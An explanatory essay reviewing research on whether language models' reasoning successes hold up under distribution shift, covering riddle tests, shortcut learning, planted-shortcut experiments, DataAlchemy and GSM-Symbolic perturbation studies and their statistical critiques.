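# Does brittleness under distribution shift show that language models' reasoning successes are insufficient?

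## The argument and what "insufficient" can mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers have also trained them to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science. In August 2026, OpenAI's models solved ten major open problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. Similar systems can still fail on questions that most people find easy, and researchers disagree about what those failures imply about the successes.

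*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions that no longer contain a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Each model answered every item ten times. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while a hundred adults showed the reverse pattern, with 50.5% and 80.5%. In nine out of ten wrong answers to altered riddles, the models supplied a trick that the question didn't contain. All nine models ran with extended reasoning off, so the result covers only answers given without it.

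Critics build an argument on results like this one. In its general form it runs:

1. Language models succeed on problems that resemble those in their training data.
2. Their accuracy falls under distribution shift, that is, when the problems differ from the ones they learned from.
3. Surface correlations explain both facts. A surface correlation is a link in the training data between a superficial feature of a problem, such as a keyword, and its answer. A model that relies on one does well while the link holds and badly once it breaks.
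4. Training produces internal structure, meaning representations and computations inside the network. Structure that works only where those correlations hold is not enough for reasoning, even if it causes the answers.
5. So the models' successes are insufficient.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Experiments can settle premise 2, but only for the models and problems tested. Premise 3, that surface correlations explain the pattern, is harder to establish because accuracy can fall for other reasons. Fascendini and colleagues partly tested it by giving each model the first 40% of an unaltered riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). As premise 3 predicts, the better a model had memorised a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely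 it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76), where a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

However, the premises support the conclusion only for successes that surface correlations explain. Someone can accept everything about the cowboy riddle and still hold that a model finds a new proof in some other way. Even among the riddles, the explanation fits some models better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped searching for a trick on most of the altered ones, while each of the other eight models kept searching on more than a third.

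### How developers train the models

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple numerical units in layers, joined by connections that each carry an adjustable weight. Developers train it by showing it text with the next word hidden. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026): after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the network should give a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes". A separate program compares the network's guess with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable next time. In practice the unit is a token, which can be a word or part of one, and the network learns to estimate

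P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages of training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Pretraining on text that often runs to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues any passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the same network using examples of good answers and human rankings of its replies.

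Learning to predict tokens can amount to learning to solve a problem. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which one slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence with sixteen tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end, so predicting the next token meant predicting the next move. A model that did this consistently for any scrambled board would arguably have learned to solve the puzzle. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a network can do nothing but predict tokens because its developers trained it to predict tokens. One has to examine the trained network to find out what it computes, because one can't tell from the training objective alone.

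A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before an answer. In this training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), chains of thought began as a prompting technique in 2022, when users got better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems by asking a model to "think step by step". OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this unprompted. The written steps go back into the network as input, so a reasoning model can handle problems with many dependent steps that no network of this type could finish in a single pass. Mathematics and code suit this training well because a program can check and reward the results automatically. There is a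 separate dispute about whether the text records how the model reached its answer.

### Two ways for a distribution to shift

The training distribution is the mix of examples a model learned from, including their relative frequencies. Bhatia's model learned from boards and solutions that Bhatia generated, which anyone could inspect. A commercial model's training distribution is a large part of the internet plus whatever the company added in posttraining, and outsiders mostly have to guess what it contains. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the problems on which someone tests or uses the model.

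One kind of shift changes which problems appear. *EsoLang-Bench (2026)* tests models on programming tasks in languages that very few people use. Leading models scored 0% on the medium-difficulty tasks in two of them, Whitespace and Unlambda. *EsoLang-Bench* argues that difficulty cannot be the reason, since models remain accurate when the same algorithms are written in Rust and other less common mainstream languages. That seems right, but a good human programmer who had barely seen Whitespace would also write it poorly, so the drop may reflect missing knowledge of the language as much as missing reasoning.

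The other kind changes how a feature relates to the answer. *The Model Says Walk (2026)* uses a question in ordinary words about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away when the car needs cleaning. A short distance normally favours walking, but here the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The experimenters compared the probabilities of the two answers directly after the question, so the models could not write a chain of thought first. Six of the seven models, all but GPT-OSS-120B, gave "walk" the higher probability in all six phrasings. The distance affected the models' answers more than the goal did. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the stated goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

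Let *x* be the full text of a problem, *y* its right answer and *f* some surface feature of *x*, such as a short distance or the form of a riddle. If the problem is well posed, *x* determines *y*, and no shift can change that. A shift can change p(*x*), how often each problem appears, and with it p(*y* | *f*), how often a given answer is right when the feature is present. Suppose that 95 of every 100 riddle-shaped questions in the training data hide a trick. A procedure that always looks for the trick is what researchers call a shortcut, and it takes the right approach to 95% of these questions. It does just as well on new riddles with the same proportion of tricks, though p(*x*) has changed. On a set in which half the questions have no trick, it is right about half the time, however familiar the wording.

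The two kinds of test therefore do not support the argument equally. Failures in rare programming languages bear on premise 2 but do not establish the cause. The car wash test also bears on premise 3, because the experimenters varied the suspected cue and the answer changed with it.

Critics usually point to brittleness, which is a large loss of accuracy after a change that leaves a problem's logic and difficulty the same. The altered riddles are a borderline case by that definition, because removing the trick changed their logic but also made them easier for people.

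### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that language models' reasoning successes are insufficient is incomplete until we say what they are insufficient for. The critical literature contains at least three answers, and evidence that is relevant to one can be irrelevant to another.

On the mildest reading, the successes are insufficient as evidence that a model reasons, because something other than reasoning could have produced them. Fascendini and colleagues take this line when they cite the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for whom a correct output was only the first step in explaining intelligent behaviour. Signs of contamination, meaning that test problems or close variants of them were in the training data, support this reading, as does any simple procedure that earns the same score. Success on a problem that neither memory nor a shortcut could have solved counts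 against it, and the obvious candidate is a problem that nobody had solved before. One can hold this view without deciding whether the models reason. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many breakdowns, including performance that looks adequate but proves unstable, and expressly decline to settle whether the models reason as people do.

A stronger claim is that the successes are insufficient as reasoning, meaning that the models aren't reasoning even when they get the answer right. Whether that is true depends on the definition of reasoning. In an earlier essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell ties reasoning to abstraction, so that someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not just 23 + 37. Millière and Buckner set out a range of philosophical standards. At the demanding end, Paul Boghossian requires a thinker who takes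 the premises to justify the conclusion. Nicholas Shea's distinction is easier to test. He separates computations tied to particular contents, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from procedures that run the same way whatever the content, such as inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A".

Brittleness matters only under some of these definitions. If reasoning requires beliefs and language models have none, then even a model that never made a mistake would not be reasoning. Brittleness does matter under a standard like Shea's, because a procedure indifferent to content should still work when the content changes. Under that standard, evidence that a model's answers come from associations tied to particular content would support the critics. Their opponents would need to find a general procedure inside a model and show, by altering part of the model's internal activity, that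 its answers depend on that procedure.

The third complaint is that the successes may be insufficient for reliance, meaning that they do not justify trusting a model with the next problem. Whether they do depends on how often the model fails, how predictably, and whether anyone would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. When success had to hold across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. That figure is weaker evidence of unreliable reasoning because the team kept only starting questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong, and because 73% of the wrong answers involved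 visual perception, which means much of the shortfall concerns perception rather than reasoning.

We can sometimes rely on a system that doesn't reason. Mitchell's example in Quanta Magazine is AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which seems to work even though it uses statistical associations that nobody can spell out. Conversely, a person who reasons well may be too careless to trust with the accounts. An outside check can also make an unreliable source usable, as when a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a model's proof.

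### Who holds what

James Fodor makes the critical case in an essay on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He argues that high scores are weak evidence of general ability, because test questions leak into the training data and developers fit their models to the tests. He takes altered problems and studies of the models' internals to show that the models absorb statistical regularities without learning the structure of the task, and he expects reasoning models to share this fault because they imitate the steps of worked solutions. His formal conclusion is about benchmark scores as evidence, but he also denies that reasoning models genuinely reason and doubts that their abilities will carry over to real work. The points about leaked questions and fitted models support only the conclusion about evidence; the other two claims rest on the altered problems and the internal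 studies. Fodor was writing in early 2025 and acknowledged that reasoning models were then too new for much independent testing.

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, grants far more. Her summary of reasoning models for Quanta Magazine begins "It works", and *Jagged Intelligence* credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with help on long-standing research problems. She worries mostly about relying on these systems, because one that is right for the wrong reasons may fail without warning when the problems change, especially in fields where nobody can check the answer mechanically.

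Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University also accepts the results ("We are in wondrous times") but disputes the usual explanation for them. His working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He also hypothesizes that a chain of thought helps by making the model more likely to produce a good answer, regardless of what the words in the chain mean. Together, these make up the claim about reasoning itself, and he presents it as open to revision.

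Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects premise 2. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Farajtabar and other Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity. Bubeck calls the Apple results wrong, blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He maintains that the models reason as a human would, and thinks it is more productive in any case to ask what they can do. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including the critics Mitchell and Kambhampati, acknowledged that failures found in some models, especially smaller open ones, may not carry over to the newest.

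## How training can reward a shortcut instead of a rule

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that surface correlations explain both the successes and the failures. Nobody programs a network to rely on keywords, so the critics need to explain why training would lead it to do so.

### A keyword that works 95% of the time

Some word problems need addition and others need subtraction. "Ben has five apples and Ana has three more than Ben. How many does Ana have?" needs addition. "Ana has five apples, three more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" uses almost the same words but needs subtraction. A model could learn the rule, which is to work out who has more and choose the operation from that, or it could learn to add whenever the word "more" appears.

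Suppose that 95% of the training problems containing "more" need addition. A model that adds whenever it sees "more" scores 95% on these problems. It scores 50% on a test where the word is unrelated to the operation and half the problems need addition, and 5% on a test where only 5% need addition. A model that follows the correct rule gets every problem right in all three cases.

Because training only reduces prediction error on the training problems, it can separate two procedures only where they give different answers. With a perfect link, the keyword and the rule would agree on every training problem, and no amount of further data from that source would favour one over the other. With a 95% link the data does count against the keyword, but not by much. A model that relies on the word does best by giving addition a probability of 0.95. Its average error, in the logarithmic measure that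 developers use to train language models, is then

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits per problem,

compared with 0 for the rule and 1 for a coin toss. Attending to a single word has removed about 71% of the error.

Researchers had found the same problem in image recognition years earlier. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected the cases and explained them all as shortcuts. As a demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once location no longer predicted the shape.

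A network could have classified those training images correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test scores can't distinguish these procedures as long as the test images share the layout of the training images. The standard test uses a random part of the data that was set aside before training, which guarantees that the layout is the same. Geirhos and colleagues also noted that a convolutional network could not have used location, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. So which procedure a network learns depends on its design as well as on the data.

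Geirhos and colleagues also gave some less artificial examples. Networks that recognised cows on grass missed them on beaches. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues warned that simply enlarging a dataset does not remove such opportunities for shortcuts, because grazing cows really do stand on grass. They also pointed out that animals and students take shortcuts. For example, rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint.

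### When training favours the rule

If prediction error were the whole story, a 95% link would always lose to a rule that is right every time, given enough data. Networks also tend to find simple functions before complicated ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two pressures in one formula. They treat the network as an ideal learner that picks the candidate model *p* with the lowest total cost:

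cost(p) = L(p) + N · E[D(p* ‖ p)]

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each example using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, *p**. A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than the rule but more extra bits per example, so the rule has the lower total once there are enough examples.

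The keyword problem shows how much the shortcut's reliability matters. Suppose the rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the keyword procedure.

| Share of "more" problems that need addition | Extra cost of the keyword per problem | Training problems needed before the rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 bits | about 11,000 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | about 35,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | about 124,000 |
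| 100% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

Training therefore favours the rule when the shortcut fails often, the data contains many examples of it failing, and the rule is easy to encode. Varied data helps by making the shortcut less reliable overall. If half the training problems came from a textbook in which "more" nearly always means addition and half from one in which it nearly always means subtraction, the word alone would not show which operation to use.

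More data can also hurt. Marty and colleagues describe a second case, in which the robust rule leaves some uncertainty that incidental details of the source would reduce. Memorising those details becomes worthwhile only when the learner has a great deal of data, and the learner then fails on examples from a source it has not seen. This is less of a danger in arithmetic, where the correct rule already determines the answer, than in predicting text by people who make characteristic mistakes.

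One test of the theory used images of handwritten digits. The networks had to judge whether a digit was above or below five, and could use its shape, a colour that was only sometimes informative, or a watermark whose patterns they would have to memorise. As the amount of training data increased, the features the networks relied on changed in the way the formula predicted. This is good evidence for the trade-off in small image classifiers. Nobody can do the same calculation for a commercial language model, because it would require knowing how reliable each shortcut is in the training data and how many bits it takes to describe each rule.

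### Rewarding only the final answer

In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess earns as much as a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper about science benchmarks, conjectures that this encourages models to guess an answer and then check it, since guessing always earns at least as much as giving up. The paper makes no causal claim and names a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Guessing and checking doesn't have to involve a surface correlation. Mathematicians do it too, and it works on any problem where checking an answer is easier than deriving it.

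Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, try to prove something stronger. They divide each problem into its logical structure *C*, a shortcut feature *S* and irrelevant noise, and write *R* for the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

- On the training distribution, *R* is independent of *C* given *S*. Once one knows the shortcut feature, knowing the logical structure as well does not help to predict the reward.
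- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the structure, in the sense that a network needs far fewer examples to learn it.

Given these, a model can earn all the available reward from *S* alone, and training tends to settle on that solution because it is easier to reach. Chen and colleagues then consider a shifted set of test problems. Let η be the share of problems on which the shortcut still agrees with the logic, and let δ be the smallest average loss that the model can have on the others. The loss on the first share is at least zero, so the expected loss over the whole set satisfies

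loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ.

If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the keyword procedure has η = 0.05 and δ = 1 on the reversed test. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 95%, and the procedure's actual error rate was 95%. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so extra data reduces the bound only if it adds new kinds of problems on which the old shortcut fails.

The inequality follows easily from its assumptions, so the argument depends on whether they hold. The bound applies to a model that already relies on the shortcut alone. The first assumption is meant to explain why a model would do so, but it holds exactly only when the shortcut never fails in training. If a keyword predicts the answer on 95% of training problems, the assumption is false, because the logical structure still determines which answer is rewarded on the other 5%. Chen and colleagues allow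 the assumption to hold approximately, but by the reasoning of Marty and colleagues, even a small departure from it adds up over enough examples. Many hard problems may also have no easy feature that predicts the answer, and so no *S* to learn. The argument therefore establishes that final-answer rewards permit shortcuts, but whether they produce them in a given model depends on the training problems.

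The paper's experiments compare final-answer supervision with process supervision, which scores each step. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, all small by current standards. The researchers took 472 problems from the MATH benchmark and made a second version of each with an altered rule, such as addition coming before multiplication. With final-answer supervision, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. With process supervision, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. The other two models lost 24 to 30 points with final-answer supervision and about 11 with process supervision. Models trained with final-answer supervision often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one.

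This supports the claim that the form of supervision matters. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the usual order of operations, which the model is instructed to set aside in the altered problems, is a general and correct rule rather than a surface correlation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that much larger models may behave differently.

### Planted shortcuts

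A drop in accuracy alone does not show what procedure a model was using. The cleanest way to find out is to build a known shortcut into the training data, test the model where that shortcut fails, and check whether its wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would give. Yang, Li and colleagues did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026).

Researchers trained six-layer networks from scratch to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the model should double 2 to get 4, square it to get 16, keep the 6, and add 1 to reach 7. Its chain of thought records each nested step and its result. In each of six versions of the task, some feature of that record always agreed with the right answer during training. In one version, the feature was a value from deep inside the calculation, which the model could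 copy. In another, it was whether the answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. The test problems had the same format, but the feature no longer tracked the answer.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues used the same expressions to train a "recursive model", a network of the same kind that solves each nested step in a fresh context. That context contains only the current step, so it doesn't include the planted feature.

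| Planted feature | Chain of thought: accuracy before the shift | Chain of thought: accuracy after | Answers after the shift that match the shortcut | Recursive model: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a deep nested step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number inside a nested step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant values | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
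| Combination of values near the answer | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Combination weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

After the shift, between 69.7% and 99.3% of all answers were the ones the shortcut predicted. If the planted feature never matched the right answer in these tests, the shortcut accounts for roughly 80% to 100% of the errors. The task was not too hard for a network of this size, since the recursive models' architecture learned the rule when it could not read the shortcut.

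Yang and colleagues explain the result in terms of description length, much as Marty and colleagues do. They call a procedure a shortcut if it agrees with the intended rule on every training example and takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose a network has to accept strings in which a block of 0s precedes an equally long block of 1s, and training covers only strings of up to four characters. Only two of those strings qualify, 01 and 0011. A list of the two can take fewer bits to describe than a procedure that counts, but a network that uses the list will reject every longer string it should accept.

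They also prove that such a preference can make a model fail on a subproblem it saw in training. If the shortest procedure that fits the complete training records is shorter than any procedure that looks only at the current subproblem, the model will answer at least one training subproblem correctly inside the full record but incorrectly when it appears alone.

After training on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle solved 99.9% of new boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it played exactly the moves of the algorithm that had generated the training data. It can't have memorised the solutions, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But it failed on a board one move away from being solved, and when given a finished board it moved tiles anyway, with over 97% confidence in its first mistakes. Although every training solution passes through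 a nearly finished board just before the end, almost none starts from one, because only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Nobody deliberately planted a shortcut in the training data, and Bhatia's test does not identify the procedure the model learned. It does show that a model can solve nearly all hard, unseen problems and still fail on the easiest ones.

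Yang and colleagues found a similar limit on length without planting any features in the training data. They trained on records of up to 595 tokens. Accuracy with a chain of thought was 99.6% on new problems in the upper half of that range, 79.0% on records up to a quarter longer, 24.5% on those between a quarter and a half longer, and between 6% and 14% beyond that. The recursive model stayed above 92% up to five times the training length. The planted tests are stronger evidence for premise 3, since the cause of the errors in Yang and colleagues' results can't be identified from the errors themselves. But the planted features agreed with the answer in every training example, so the data gave no reason to prefer the rule. The planted tests don't show how often ordinary training data contains a link that reliable.

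### DataAlchemy

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, which reports the best-known experiment of this kind. They built a set of artificial problems called DataAlchemy so that they would know everything a model had seen in training. Each problem asks the model to transform a string of letters. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction "F1 F2", the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. There are 456,976 possible four-letter inputs. The standard model was a very small, four-layer version of GPT-2.

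Zhao and colleagues trained models on some combinations and tested them on others. They counted a response as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer matched exactly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| The other three pairs of F1 and F2 | F1 then F1 | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 0% |
| F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 0% |
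| Four-letter strings | Strings of two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

Accuracy also fell to zero when the test strings contained letters that were new to the model, or familiar letters in a new order. Models trained on two-step problems could not solve problems with one or three steps. They tended to produce an output of the usual length whatever the question, such as four letters in reply to a string of five. In the format tests, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, and accuracy declined steadily as they made more changes. Inserting tokens reduced accuracy the most. Changing the letters and operations had a large effect, while changing the rest of the prompt had almost none.

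A model trained only on "F1 then F2" answered every "F2 then F1" problem correctly but wrote the wrong intermediate step each time. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that still applied F1 first would get the right answer by luck. When the researchers added a third operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, accuracy on swapped pairs was zero for both steps and answers. From these results, they conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage", a kind of pattern matching that works only near the training distribution.

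Some of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning. A model trained only on F2 has no information about what F1 means, and neither would a person given the same examples. Deleting a letter from the question changes the problem, so a different answer isn't strictly brittleness. The results on new lengths are more informative, because moving the first letter to the end works the same way on five letters as on four.

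The models in the second row of the table had seen F1 in first position and F1 in second position, and needed only to put the two together. They wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but got the answer wrong in 99.99% of cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, they continued as if the problem were "F1 then F2", the nearest thing in their training data. Training included only three of the four possible pairs of operations, so every training problem that began with F1 went on to F2. The models may therefore have learned to apply F2 after F1, a shortcut that always gave the right answer in training.

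If that is right, a few counterexamples should be enough to stop the model from using the shortcut, and they were. The researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further) on data of which 0.015% showed the missing kind of problem, and it quickly learned to handle the rest. That share of the full set of inputs is about 70 strings. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of inputs on which the model works. But 70 examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of other strings, so the model must already have had most of what it needed and learned from the new examples which operation to use.

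The paper also includes a theorem that limits the error on shifted problems to the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and shifted distributions. This is an upper bound, so the error need not grow with distance, and a model that had learned the true rule would satisfy the bound without making any errors.

### From small models to large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the first version of the paper, Sean Goedecke objects for three reasons to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from an experiment like this. First, rotating letters is computation that follows a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course, which is why the chains of real reasoning models are full of words like "wait". Second, the model was far too small to reason. Goedecke puts it at about 600,000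 parameters, and the latest version of the paper lists the standard model at only 68,000. Third, the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

The first objection is right that DataAlchemy's task never requires a model to search for a method or abandon one, so it can't show whether models do that well. The task is still relevant under Nicholas Shea's standard, because moving the first letter to the end should work the same way whatever the letters are, and the models did not learn to do this in a way that carried over to new letters. The objection about people is also fair, but it doesn't apply to all the critics, since the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues included people.

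In the later version of the paper, the researchers repeated the tests with larger models, of up to three billion parameters, and found the same collapse. They also fine-tuned two large pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems. Both reached 100% on the kind of problem they had practised. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After practising two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems, while on three-step problems LLaMA scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%. With random changes to 5% of the question, accuracy was 32.3% for LLaMA and 10.0% for Qwen, and with changes to 30% it was close to zero for both.

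Zhao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that their findings apply to real language models. It does rule out the idea that the small models failed only because they were small. But the large models had just been through 24,000 rounds of training, with 128 examples in each, on a single narrow task. Shifting letters by 13 places is a well-known cipher called ROT13, which a model with broad pretraining has very likely met. Such a model's failure to apply one operation after practising pairs suggests that the fine-tuning had narrowed its behaviour, and doesn't show what it could do beforehand. The results support the conclusion that when the training data makes a shortcut perfectly reliable, a larger network is likely to take it as well. They don't show how often the much more varied training of commercial models meets that condition.

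Later experiments on combining skills suggest that the variety of the training data and the training method both affect how well models generalise. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string transformations much like those in DataAlchemy, but with 24 operations instead of two. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final string substantially improved accuracy across chains of different lengths. Final-answer rewards therefore helped models generalise here, although by Chen and colleagues' argument they invite shortcuts.

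*Select and Improve* (2026) found that this benefit depends on the fine-tuning data. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. If the fine-tuning data had included some two-problem chains, reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five problems. If the data had included only single problems, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the models could already solve each problem separately. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier work in which models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone.

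Results in mathematics itself are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed both. Models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to combine them. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills that the training had reinforced thoroughly.

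## Tests that change the wording, numbers or rules of a problem

Outsiders can't plant shortcuts in a commercial model's training data, so they usually take a problem the model can solve, change something that shouldn't matter, and see whether the model still solves it.

Many of these tests start from a template, a problem with blanks for the names and numbers. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, give an example about a cook who peels N₁ shrimps a minute and sautés N₂ shrimps in T minutes. The time she needs for a given total is always

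total / N₁ + (total / N₂) × T.

Filling in the blanks, or editing the text around them, produces versions like these:

| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claire peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté 90? | 45 minutes |
| Names | Sophia peels 6 onions a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté 90? | 45 minutes |
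| Numbers | Claire peels 8 shrimps a minute and sautés 40 in 15 minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté 160? | 80 minutes |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus "Ten of the shrimps are smaller than the rest." | 45 minutes |
| Spelling | Claire peels 6 shrmips a minute and sautés 30 in 10 mintues. How long does she need to peel and sauté 90? | 45 minutes |

A model that has learned the procedure should solve all five. A lower score on the altered versions is evidence of brittleness only if they are as easy as the original and still make sense, and if the drop is larger than chance would produce. On 100 problems, the score of a model with 95% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The model could easily score 93% on one set and 97% on another of equal difficulty.

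### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, ranging from open ones with two billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out a chain of thought.

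For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new sets. The drop was largest for small models such as Gemma2-9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mathstral-7B, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

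They also suggested contamination as an explanation, since the GSM8K questions are public. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the original questions and can solve a share *x* of any others. It will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*x* on the originals and *x* on the new versions, a drop of *c*(1 − *x*). If it has memorised a fifth of the answers and solves 85% of unfamiliar questions, it will lose 3 points. Its original score would then overstate its ability, but the 85% would still count as evidence of ability, because the model can't have got those answers by recalling the originals.

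Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to differences in scores across the 50 new sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model made mistakes at random on 15% of questions, its score on each set would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 16 points. The spread shows that the models made mistakes on questions whose method they could often carry out, but not that particular names or numbers caused the mistakes.

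Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical test that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The researchers also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

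Długosz and colleagues then varied the format of the worked examples. Phi-2 still lost accuracy when it solved the problems in words, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns copied from the training data.

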